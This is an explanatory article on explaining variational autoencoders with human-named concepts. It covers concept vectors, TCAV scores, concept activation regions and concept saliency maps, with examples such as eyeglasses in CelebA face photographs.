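# Explaining generative models with human-named concepts: concept attribution for autoencoders

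## What does it mean to explain a generative model with named concepts?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of data to produce new examples of the same kind, such as new faces from a collection of faces. One design is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced as a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. These numbers are the model's latent variables ("latent" because the data contain only the images, not the numbers), and the space of all their combinations is the latent space. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) presents VAEs as one of two cornerstone families of latent variable models, but devotes its core to diffusion models, a newer design used in today's leading image generators.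 VAEs are still convenient for studying how a model's internal numbers relate to human words, because they have an explicit encoder and a fairly small latent space.

In this field, a concept is a property that people have a word for and can point to in examples, such as eyeglasses, a smile or the stripes of a zebra. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes concepts as the units in which people can understand an explanation. A concept attribution is a statement, computed from the model, of how a latent variable, a region of the input or an output relates to a concept. For example, "latent variable 17 is associated with eyeglasses" is a concept attribution if a computation on the model supports it.

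Much of the research uses CelebA, a dataset of face photographs from MMLab, a computer-vision laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. MMLab's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 yes/no attributes for each image. One attribute is eyeglasses, which are a simple example because they sit in a known part of the face and most people would agree on whether they are there. An ordinary VAE trains on the images alone, so researchers can use the attributes afterwards to find out how its latent variables relate to glasses.

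### How a variational autoencoder works

In *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, Brocki and Chung (2019) trained a VAE on face photographs from CelebA. Each photograph is 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 49,152 numbers. The latent space has 400 dimensions, so everything the decoder receives about a face has to be encoded in 400 numbers.

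The encoder does not assign an image a single point in latent space. For each latent variable it computes a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and these describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) range of values that would suit the image. The model then draws one value from that range:

z = μ + σ × ε

Here z is the sampled value of the latent variable and ε is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in ε, outside the encoder, so training can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result and adjust the encoder accordingly. The decoder computes a probability distribution over images from the sampled values. People usually call the centre of that distribution the reconstruction.

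The model also needs a prior, the distribution that the latent variables should follow before the encoder receives any image. Kingma and Welling's example uses the standard Gaussian, in which every latent variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of the rest. The prior makes the model generative, because one can produce a new face by drawing 400 numbers from it and decoding them, without a photograph or the encoder. This works only if the encoder places real photographs in roughly the region that the prior covers. Otherwise, the random draws would land in places where the decoder has never trained.

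Training therefore has to balance two demands. For an image x, it maximises

L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over latent values z for the image x, p(x | z) is the probability the decoder gives to the image given z, and p(z) is the prior. E is the average over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder makes the original image probable given the encoder's latent values. If the decoder describes each pixel by a Gaussian of fixed width, a high value means a small squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Subtracting it penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from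 the prior.

For Gaussians, the penalty for each latent variable is exactly ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, and if it keeps those values for every image, it carries no information about any of them. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2 to the penalty. Shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1, so that the decoder receives an almost exact value, adds about 1.8. Training therefore favours encoding information about an image only where this improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Heavy dark frames probably meet that condition because they change many pixels, but thin wire frames may not, in which case the model can lose them altogether.

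Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to each training image. But that requires an integral over every possible setting of the latent variables, which is intractable for a neural decoder, so training maximises a lower bound, L(x), instead. The gap between L(x) and log p(x) equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of latent values that could have produced the image, so raising L(x) tends to improve the generator and bring the encoder closer to that true distribution. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) accordingly describes the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder.

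The VAE objective has no term for eyeglasses. Its reconstruction term encourages the model to encode information about glasses, but neither term determines which latent variables carry it. Swapping latent variables 17 and 212 in both networks leaves L(x) unchanged. The objective also doesn't explicitly require that glasses occupy one variable rather than a blend of forty. As the 2019 introduction notes, researchers have often used VAEs to search for semantically meaningful factors, but the objective does not require the factors to be meaningful.

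### Why there is no class score to explain

Many methods for explaining neural networks assume a classifier. A classifier trained on CelebA's attributes would have 40 output units, one per attribute, and the activation of the eyeglasses unit would be its class score for eyeglasses. An ordinary saliency map is the gradient of that score with respect to the input pixels. For each pixel, it gives how much the score would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. Displayed as an image, the map is brightest where small changes affect the score most. If the classifier works as hoped, the bright area lies over the eyeglass frames.

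In a VAE with 400 latent variables and 49,152 output pixel values, none of these numbers is a score for a named concept such as eyeglasses. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) formalize this difficulty in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*. A method that rates the importance of input features first needs one component of the model's output to explain. In their supervised example, a predictor for prostate cancer, this component is easy to choose because the outputs have known meanings. One is the probability of mortality with treatment, another is the probability without it, and the difference between them is the effect of the treatment. The axes of a latent space have no such labels. One could correctly compute the gradient of latent variable 17 and display it as a map, but nobody would know what the map represented.

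There are two ways around this, and they answer different questions. Crabbé and van der Schaar combine all the components, weighting each by its own value for the image. They hold the latent vector f(x) of the image x fixed and explain its inner product with the latent vector of a varying input. For importance methods whose scores add up to the output, the pixel scores add up to the squared length of f(x), apart from a constant. The resulting map shows which pixels mattered to the representation as a whole. The method needs no labels, but without them the map does not show which pixels mattered for eyeglasses in particular.

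Brocki and Chung instead use labelled photographs to find a concept vector, a direction in latent space that represents the concept, and measure how strongly an image's latent representation aligns with it. This measure replaces the class score in an ordinary saliency method. The VAE was trained without labels, but the explanation needs them because the name "eyeglasses" comes from the people who annotated the photographs. A user can also choose the examples by hand or let a clustering algorithm group them, but a cluster becomes a named concept only after someone has looked at it and named it.

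### Three questions about eyeglasses

"What does this VAE have to do with eyeglasses?" can be read as at least three questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Explaining a generative model with a named concept can mean finding where the concept lies in latent space. For glasses, one encodes many photographs with glasses and many without, then compares the two groups. They may differ in a single latent variable, along a direction that mixes many variables, or in no simple way. The result describes how the encoder sorts photographs and does not yet involve the pixels the decoder generates.

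Explaining a generative model with named concepts can also mean finding which pixels in a given photograph the encoder links to a concept. The method takes a number that measures the photograph's position relative to the concept and computes the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels, as in a saliency map. Any mistake in locating the concept carries over to the result, because the number depends on that location. Even if the location is right, the result can be wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the pixels, while removing a pair of glasses is a large change to many of them.

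Explaining a generative model with named concepts can also mean showing how the decoded picture changes when one changes a concept in latent space. This is an experiment on the decoder in which one moves a latent vector towards, for example, "glasses", decodes it before and after the move, and compares the images.

Location and pixel attribution concern the encoder, which does not share its weights with the decoder. Training makes the encoder an approximate inverse of the decoder on the training photographs, but an edited latent vector may be one that no photograph would produce, and the objective puts little constraint on what the decoder makes of it. Correlations in the data can also cause unintended changes. If the people with glasses in the training photographs are older on average, the direction from "no glasses" to "glasses" may separate the two groups well, and its pixel map may be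 brightest around the eyes, yet moving along that direction may give the decoded face grey hair and wrinkles as well as glasses. The encoder results would be accurate, but they would not predict this effect of the edit.

Which question matters depends on the use. For photo editing, it is the question about the decoder. In their second application, Brocki and Chung trained a VAE on maps of gene activity across a slice of a mouse's olfactory bulb to see which spots of the tissue go with a given anatomical layer. That is a question about the encoder, and would be even if the decoder produced poor maps.

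### Explaining a VAE, and explaining with one

Here the VAE is the model being explained. Much research with similar vocabulary uses autoencoders to explain some other model, and success there is little evidence that anyone understands the autoencoder.

The Causal Concept Effect, a measure described in Gupta and Narayanan's survey, addresses a weakness of earlier concept methods for classifiers. If all vertical lines in the training images are red and all horizontal ones green, a classifier that has learned only the orientation of lines will still look sensitive to colour. The remedy is to generate counterfactual images that differ in the concept of interest, and to compare the classifier's average output with the concept present and with it absent. A VAE can generate these images, but the measure then explains the classifier, and the VAE could be as opaque as before.

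More recently, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) used an idea from the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder variant that represents inputs with entries from a finite codebook, to discover concepts in the hidden states of a large language model. Sparse autoencoders are also tools for studying the network they are trained on. They aim to split its internal representation into features with one meaning each.

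Explanations also differ in when the concepts are named. Gupta and Narayanan distinguish post-hoc explanations, which researchers derive from a finished model, from ante-hoc ones, where concepts are part of the training. Locating eyeglasses in an ordinary CelebA VAE is post-hoc, and the explanation may not fit the model. The best-known ante-hoc design is the concept bottleneck model, which passes its information through a layer whose units are trained to match named concepts. The open question for this design is whether each unit carries its concept and nothing else.

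A model's architecture can include concepts that have no names. A supervised concept bottleneck model trains on images, concept labels and class labels together. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), by contrast, introduces the Learnable Concept-Based Model, a classifier that trains without concept labels and treats the concepts as latent variables. Its objective is much like a VAE's, with a reconstruction term, a divergence from a prior and an additional term for predicting the class. A person still has to look at each concept and decide what, if anything, to call it.

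### Images made from known factors

CelebA relies on annotations to identify which photographs show eyeglasses. Rendered datasets don't need annotations for this kind of information, because a program drew each image from a list of recorded settings.

The simplest dataset in common use is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), which contains 737,280 images of a flat shape generated from six factors: colour, shape, scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Colour is always white, so only five factors vary. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and the scale takes six values, with 40,960 combinations of rotation and position for each shape at each scale. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 images of an object in a simple room, also generated from six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, which take ten values each, and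 the object's scale, shape and orientation.

Both datasets contain every combination of their factors exactly once, which matters as much as the known settings. Hearts appear as often on the left as on the right, and a red floor appears as often with a red wall as with a green one. In CelebA's face photographs, by contrast, heavy makeup and lipstick tend to occur together, and Brocki and Chung describe their latent representations as intertwined. On dSprites, a researcher can study how a latent variable relates to scale without worrying that scale is correlated with another factor. But neither dataset contains anything as complicated as a face, so a method that finds the scale of a heart may still fail to find glasses in a photograph.

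## How is a named concept located in an autoencoder's latent space?

One way to locate eyeglasses in the latent space of a VAE is to compare averages. One encodes many photographs of people with glasses and averages their latent vectors, does the same for photographs without glasses, and subtracts:

v = mean(z with glasses) − mean(z without glasses)

Here z is the latent vector of a photograph (one can use the encoder's means μ to avoid random sampling) and v is the concept vector for eyeglasses. In a VAE with 400 latent variables, v has 400 components. Component 17 is zero if latent variable 17 has the same average in photographs with and without glasses, and far from zero if the two averages differ a lot. The method therefore works even if no single latent variable represents glasses.

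In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues computed such vectors for the attributes in CelebA. Their model combined a VAE with a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. For some attributes, including eyeglasses and bangs, adding the vector to a face's latent representation and decoding the result changed the picture recognisably. *ConEx* (2026), a method for making saliency maps, still computes its concept vectors as differences of means because these are more robust to perturbations than vectors from a trained classifier.

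### The concept score

The vector v describes a difference between two groups. To find out how a single photograph relates to glasses, one multiplies each component of its latent vector by the matching component of v and adds up the products:

S = v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₄₀₀z₄₀₀

This dot product is the concept score, which Brocki and Chung use in place of a class score. They averaged over 2,000 images for each attribute. They took the idea of the score from White's *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), which uses the same dot product to detect attributes. To detect glasses, for example, one picks a threshold, such as the score halfway between the two group averages, and counts every photograph above it as showing glasses.

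White tried this on CelebA with a VAE trained without labels. The detector was 95% accurate for eyeglasses and averaged 86% over all 40 attributes, compared with 87% for the best supervised system in White's comparison. High accuracy is easy to achieve for a rare attribute, though. If only one photograph in twenty showed glasses, a detector that always output "no" would also be 95% accurate. Smiling is a better test because 48% of the faces in CelebA smile, so always outputting "no" would be only 52% accurate. White's smile detector was 87% accurate, which means a single direction in latent space captures much of what the annotators meant by smiling.

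Brocki and Chung tested the score on an artificial concept by inserting blue or black squares into half of a set of 20,000 photographs. For both colours, photographs with a square scored clearly higher than those without.

### Correlated attributes

A score that detects glasses well may still measure other things too. Suppose a latent space has only two variables, glasses and male, each either 0 or 1. There are eight photographs. Of the four people with glasses, three are men, and of the four without, one is. The average latent vector is (1, 0.75) for the wearers and (0, 0.25) for the others, so the concept vector is

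v = (1, 0.75) − (0, 0.25) = (1, 0.5)

The second component is the difference between the shares of men in the two groups. It has nothing to do with glasses, but it gives a man without glasses a glasses score of 0.5, while a woman without glasses gets 0. If both groups had equal numbers of men and women, the vector would be (1, 0) and both people would score 0.

| Person | Latent vector | Score with (1, 0.5) | Score with (1, 0) |
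|---|---|---|---|
| Woman without glasses | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Man without glasses | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Woman with glasses | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Man with glasses | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the group averages, the faulty vector still classifies all eight people correctly. So even perfect accuracy as a detector would not show that a vector represents only glasses, and neither does White's 95% accuracy.

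Larsen and colleagues warned that differences of means would have problems with highly correlated attributes, and White later ran into this problem with smiles. In CelebA, 17% of the photographs show smiling men, 31% smiling women, 25% unsmiling men and 27% unsmiling women, so men make up about 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others. In the terms of the example, the smile vector has a male component of about −0.13, and subtracting it from a face should make the face more masculine as well as less cheerful. This bias was visible in the results of an online service White had set up to add and remove smiles automatically.

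White balanced the groups by copying photographs. In the example, this would mean using the only woman with glasses and the only man without glasses three times each. Each group would then have three men and three women, and the vector would be (1, 0.5) − (0, 0.5) = (1, 0). The drawback with so few photographs is that anything else distinctive about that woman, such as a hat, would also count three times. In a dataset as large as CelebA, this matters less for common combinations but could matter for rare ones.

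Balancing also requires deciding what the concept includes. By White's figures, 75% of smiling people in CelebA have their mouths open, compared with 23% of the others. White balanced these attributes too and got separate vectors for smiling and for an open mouth, which is useful for editing photographs. But an open mouth is arguably part of many smiles, so whether it belongs in the smile vector depends on what the user means by "smile".

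Balancing also works only for attributes that have labels. CelebA labels some photographs as blurry, and White computed a blur vector, hoping to sharpen the VAE's output by subtracting it. The faces became sharper but also brighter, probably because the annotators were more likely to call a dark photograph blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White could not balance it. White instead blurred a large set of training images with a filter, encoded both versions of each image and subtracted the averages. Every photograph appears in both groups, so the groups differ only in blur. The resulting vector sharpened the faces without unrelated changes. Using this method for glasses would require drawing convincing frames onto faces, which is harder than blurring a photograph.

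A newer approach changes the vectors instead of the data. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that concepts that often occur together in CelebA, such as high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth, have vectors that point in very similar directions. It proposes computing the vectors for all concepts together, with a penalty that pushes them towards right angles to each other. If the penalty is too strong, the vectors no longer point towards their concepts. Right angles also may not suit every pair, since some concepts overlap in meaning.

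### The normal to a classifier's boundary

The other standard construction comes from research on classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to express the internal state of an image classifier in terms people understand. They collected pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and recorded the activations both sets produced in one layer of the network. Then they trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

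For an autoencoder, the latent vector z takes the place of the activations. The linear classifier learns a weight vector w and a number b, and answers "glasses" when

w · z + b > 0

The boundary between the two answers is where w · z + b equals zero. With two latent variables it is a line, and with 400 it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in 400 dimensions. The vector w is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary and points to the side with glasses. Kim and colleagues named w the concept activation vector (CAV), and many authors now also use that name for the difference of means. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) applies the method to an autoencoder, using the linear classifier to separate latent vectors of chest X-rays with and without a condition such as cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart.

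The two constructions can give different vectors for the same photographs. In the example of the eight people, a classifier that maximizes the gap between the groups returns the direction (1, 0) without any balancing, because the first variable alone separates the groups perfectly. But if that variable recorded glasses with some error, knowing that someone was a man would help predict whether he wore glasses, so the classifier would also give weight to the second variable.

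A classifier can also use a variable that is uncorrelated with the concept. Suppose the first latent variable is the sum of glasses and darkness, each 0 or 1, the second is darkness alone, and dark photographs are equally common in both groups. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly how a latent vector changes when someone puts on glasses. But this direction can't reliably detect glasses, because a dark photograph without glasses and a bright one with glasses both score 1. A classifier can separate the groups perfectly with the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the darkness and leaves only the glasses. Adding that direction to a latent vector, however, would also change the darkness.

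Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated signals distractors and show that they matter. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could measure the true direction in which the concept moved the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the linear classifier's normal was, although the normal separated the two sets better. They did not test autoencoders, but the reason lies in how linear classifiers work and should apply to any latent space. This suggests using a linear classifier's normal to detect glasses and a difference of means to add them.

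The constructions can also give similar directions. Ridge regression, which can be used as a linear classifier, penalizes large weights. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that with groups of equal size and a heavy penalty, its normal approaches the direction of the difference of means. For the eight people, a heavy penalty would therefore bring back the unwanted (1, 0.5). Two researchers who both report "the CAV for eyeglasses" may have different directions only because they chose different penalties.

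Another variant, *FastCAV* (2025), subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues show that the result always has the same direction as the difference of means and differs only in length. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) cite an average speed-up of about 46 times for FastCAV, which computes means instead of training a classifier.

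### Testing an output against a concept

With a concept vector, one can ask whether some number that a network computes from the latent vector depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues' method for this is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". If h(z) is the number and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, the sensitivity of h to the concept is the directional derivative

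D(z) = ∇h(z) · v

The gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast h changes with each latent variable, so D(z) is how fast h changes when z moves a little in the direction of v. In the standard example, h is a classifier's score for "zebra" and v stands for stripes. A positive D(z) means slightly more "stripes" in the activations would raise the picture's zebra score.

The TCAV score summarises this over many inputs:

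TCAV = (number of inputs with D(z) > 0) ÷ (number of inputs)

A score near 1 means that the concept raises the output for nearly all inputs, a score near 0 means that it lowers the output for nearly all inputs, and a score of 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction. The score counts only signs, so a tiny effect on every input gives the same result as a large one. If h were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so the score could only be 0 or 1 unless the effect was exactly zero. Kim and colleagues note that one could instead use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivities.

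An autoencoder has no class score, such as one for zebras, and the sensitivity of a single output pixel is rarely interesting. In *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*, Druc, Balu and colleagues (2022) solved this by adding an output that engineers care about, a car's drag coefficient, which measures its air resistance. They trained an ordinary, non-variational autoencoder on 1,165 car shapes. Each shape consists of 6,146 points in three dimensions, which the encoder reduces to eight latent variables. A separate network then learned to predict the drag coefficient from these eight variables, using drag values from simulations as training data.

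Druc and colleagues hand-picked nine sports cars and nine sedans as examples of those concepts, and generated 30 cuboids to represent boxiness and 30 ellipsoids to represent curviness. The autoencoder had never trained on cuboids or ellipsoids, but it could encode them because they had the same format as the cars. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier against random cars and computed the share of cars for which moving towards the concept raised the predicted drag. As expected, moving towards the less aerodynamic concepts tended to raise predicted drag much more often than moving towards the streamlined ones, and the contrast was even stronger when they trained cuboids directly against ellipsoids. The result for sports cars against sedans was unexpected. They suggest that sedans may be more aerodynamic than they had thought, or that the model represents the concept poorly.

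These scores describe how the drag network uses the latent variables, not what the decoder generates. If the drag network mispredicts the drag of boxy cars, the scores will be wrong about it too.

### Choosing the non-examples

Every construction so far needs examples without the concept, and the choice of those examples affects the result. Druc and colleagues got different vectors for "sport" depending on whether they contrasted sports cars with random cars or with sedans. Moving along the sport-against-sedan direction produced wider and larger sporty cars. The two vectors represent different ideas, sporty compared with cars in general and sporty compared with a sedan, so neither is wrong. Kim and colleagues use such contrasts deliberately to compare related concepts, such as striped textures against dotted and meshed ones.

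A well-chosen contrast can have the same effect as White's balancing. In another experiment, Druc and colleagues trained an autoencoder on ellipsoids with random proportions and a bump of varying height. To change the bump's height without affecting the rest of the shape, they had to contrast high bumps with low bumps instead of random shapes. This suggests that faces with eyeglasses should be contrasted with bare faces of similar age, sex and lighting. Random photographs from CelebA would not be matched in this way, and landscapes would be worse, because the vector would mostly separate faces from landscapes.

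Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-examples "rather arbitrary" and say earlier work largely overlooked how strongly the vectors can depend on this choice. They also deliberately constructed vectors that push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. Even with a fixed kind of non-example, a new random sample gives a somewhat different vector, so *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random quantity.

The procedure also returns a vector when the model doesn't represent the concept. With 400 latent variables, a linear boundary can separate almost any 400 photographs, even if they are labelled at random. Separating the training photographs is therefore not evidence that the model represents the concept, and the classifier has to be tested on photographs it wasn't trained on. For TCAV, Kim and colleagues add a statistical test. They repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples,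 and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This removes concepts with inconsistent effects, but not a vector that consistently mixes glasses with being male, because every random sample from CelebA has the same correlation.

### When one direction is not enough

A concept vector assumes that the concept lies in one direction, so that moving along it always adds more of the concept. Training a VAE or a classifier does not guarantee this. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example with four animals. A classifier that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras has to put each species in its own part of the latent space, but the tigers and zebras may lie at opposite corners of a square, with the lions and cows at the other two. No straight line then separates the striped animals from the plain ones, even though the network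 keeps them apart. If each corner has the same number of examples, the difference of means is zero. Eyeglasses could have the same problem if a VAE placed sunglasses and clear glasses on opposite sides of bare faces.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They start from a kernel κ(z, z′), a function that is large when two latent vectors are close together and small when they are far apart. The concept density at a point z is

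ρ(z) = average of κ(z, z⁺) − average of κ(z, z⁻)

where z⁺ runs over the examples with the concept and z⁻ over those without. The density is positive where examples of the concept predominate and negative where the others do. In the example with the animals it is positive around both the tigers and the zebras. As computing the density takes longer the more examples there are, they mark out the actual region with a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but keeps only some of the examples. The result is the concept activation region (CAR), which can have curved boundaries and several separate parts.

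In tests on classifiers of handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, regions identified concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than vectors did, especially in the later layers. Both were fitted to 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The share of a class's examples that fall inside the region, used in place of the TCAV score, correlated with the true share of examples showing the concept at 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The correlations for TCAV were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52, and it wrongly associated American crows with yellow wings.

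The comparison of scores favours regions partly because it checks each score against how often the concept occurs. If the "yellow wings" region is accurate, the share of crows inside it should match the share of crows with yellow wings. TCAV instead measures whether the output would change with the concept, and a network can represent wing colour without using it to recognise crows. The accuracy results are better evidence that one direction was too simple for these networks. But one direction is sometimes enough. In a separate study of prostate cancer patients, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear boundary for each of five tumour grades and reached accuracies between 90% and 100%.

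None of these tests involved a VAE. For a face VAE, one could fit a linear and a curved boundary to the same photographs and compare their accuracy on new ones. If the curved boundary did much better for glasses, the concept vector would be missing part of the concept. But a region does not provide one vector that a user can add to any face. The gradient of the density gives the direction in which the concept increases fastest at a point, but this direction changes from one face to the next.

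## Which parts of an image does the encoder tie to a concept?

A concept score is one number for a whole photograph. A high score for eyeglasses may come from the glasses, or from a beard if bearded people in the training data often wear them. To find out which pixels affect the score, Brocki and Chung compute its gradient with respect to the pixels and display the result as an image, the concept saliency map. Their method has six steps:

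1. Train a VAE on the photographs, without labels.
2. Encode the photographs to get their latent vectors.
3. Choose an attribute, such as eyeglasses, and split the latent vectors into those with it and those without it.
4. Compute the concept vector v as the difference between the two groups' averages.
5. Choose a photograph to explain and compute its concept score, S = v · z.
6. Compute the gradient of S with respect to each pixel value.

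The value of the map at a pixel p is

M(p) = ∂S/∂p

which is how fast the score rises as p increases. Only z depends on the pixels, because v stays fixed, so one can also write

M(p) = v₁ ∂z₁/∂p + v₂ ∂z₂/∂p + … + v₄₀₀ ∂z₄₀₀/∂p

The map is therefore a weighted sum of 400 maps, one for each latent variable, with the weights given by v. With the faulty vector (1, 0.5) from the example of the eight people, the map for glasses would be the glasses variable's map plus half the male variable's map, so some of its bright pixels could lie on a beard.

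Brocki and Chung used an encoder with five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each layer halves the width and height, so a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a grid of 4 by 4 cells with 1,024 values per cell. Two further layers reduce these to the 400 latent variables. Brocki and Chung trained the VAE for 50 passes through CelebA. Training takes the most computation, but anyone who already has a trained VAE can skip it.

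### Passing the gradient back through the encoder

The encoder's layers use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Computing the gradient means working backwards from the score through the layers to the pixels. Under the ordinary rule, each ReLU passes the gradient on if the unit's activation was positive and blocks it otherwise. This gives the correct derivative, but the resulting maps usually look noisy, so Brocki and Chung used two modified rules.

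Guided Backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, also blocks the gradient if it is negative. Rectified Gradient comes from Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* It multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient that reaches it, and passes the gradient on only if the product is above a threshold τ. For four units and a threshold of 1, the rules give these results:

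| Activation | Gradient reaching the unit | Ordinary rule passes | Guided Backpropagation passes | Rectified Gradient passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In practice the threshold is a percentile. For their visual comparisons, Kim, Seo and colleagues kept only the top 2% of products in each layer.

The modified rules produce cleaner maps, but these no longer show the gradient of the concept score, so a pixel can be missing from the map even though changing it would change the score. Kim, Seo and colleagues argue that the ordinary maps are misleading too. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with random noise and trained a classifier on the result. Its saliency maps were not blank in that corner, although the noise had nothing to do with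 the classes. But the classifier may still have responded to the noise. If a pixel's gradient isn't zero, changing that pixel does change the score, so a noisy map may accurately show that a network responds to irrelevant pixels.

### Dark glasses and black squares

Brocki and Chung show maps for the photographs with the highest concept scores, and many of them look sensible. The hat and the eyebrows stand out in the maps for those attributes. For smiling, Guided Backpropagation highlights mainly the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient highlights the teeth and cheeks. Brocki and Chung chose attributes that seemed distinct and well represented, since an attribute such as "attractive" may have no visual features in common across faces.

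For eyeglasses, the maps highlight the correct region of the face but leave the glasses themselves dark. The maps also highlight bright objects unrelated to the concept, such as the person's teeth and parts of a racket in the photograph for "wearing hat".

The fault could lie in the concept score, which may not capture the glasses, or in the gradient calculation, which may lose them on the way back to the pixels. Brocki and Chung used the planted squares to find out which. The maps for the blue and black squares both left out most of the face. The blue square was highlighted in its map, but only parts of the black square's edges were highlighted in the other. Since the concept score had detected the squares of both colours, Brocki and Chung blamed the gradient calculation.

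A likely mechanism is that some rules multiply a gradient by the activation, so the result is small where the input is near zero. Suppose a black pixel has the value 0, a white pixel has the value 1, and both have a gradient of 0.5. The same small change to either pixel would affect the score equally. But a rule that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value gives the white pixel 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the black pixel 0 × 0.5 = 0, and the black pixel would get 0 however large its gradient was.

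Strong evidence supports this explanation for Rectified Gradient. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, traced the problem to the rule's final step, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. When they removed this step and repeated the eyeglasses test on the same kind of VAE, the map highlighted the dark glasses much better, whereas the original rule had highlighted the area around them.

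They also tested the change on a classifier. They put black boxes on a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a small network to detect them, which reached 99.8% accuracy on test images. The boxes were unrelated to the rest of the picture, so a correct map should highlight the box. Rectified Gradient gave every pixel inside the box a score of zero, while the version without the multiplication highlighted the box. This is better evidence than the eyeglasses maps because the correct answer was known.

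Rescaling the pixel values doesn't solve the problem. Many classifiers take pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, where zero is middle grey. Brocki and Chung found that with this range, Rectified Gradient suppressed grey areas instead of black ones, for example in photographs of great grey owls.

Guided Backpropagation does not include the final multiplication, so that step can't explain the dark glasses in its maps. The glasses may be dark there simply because they are dark in the photograph. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class score it starts from. They also found that its maps for a picture of a tabby cat barely changed with the class in VGG16,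 a trained classifier. Something similar may happen in the encoder of a VAE, but this is a conjecture, since the proof does not cover a trained VAE.

Brocki and Chung mention that one can set negative gradients to zero to keep only the pixels that increase the score. This clipping could also hide dark objects. Making a black square brighter makes it less black, so many of its gradients are probably negative, and clipping would remove the pixels that matter. Using the absolute value of each gradient would avoid this.

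### Layers of a mouse's brain

Brocki and Chung's other dataset, which records gene activity in a mouse's olfactory bulb (the part of the brain that processes smells), has no ready-made attributes. It covers 16,573 genes, measured at 267 spots. They arranged each gene's measurements in a 32 by 32 grid and trained the VAE on the resulting images, which show where each gene is active.

The researchers made concept vectors for three anatomical layers, starting from three marker genes that earlier research had found to be especially active in those layers. The gene *Penk*, for example, marks the granular cell layer in the inner part of the tissue. For each marker, they found the 50 genes whose latent vectors correlated most strongly with the marker's and averaged those vectors. They then made saliency maps for three other genes, one per layer. The maps appeared to highlight the right layers.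 In the map for *Itm2b*, the granular cell layer stood out and the outer layers almost vanished.

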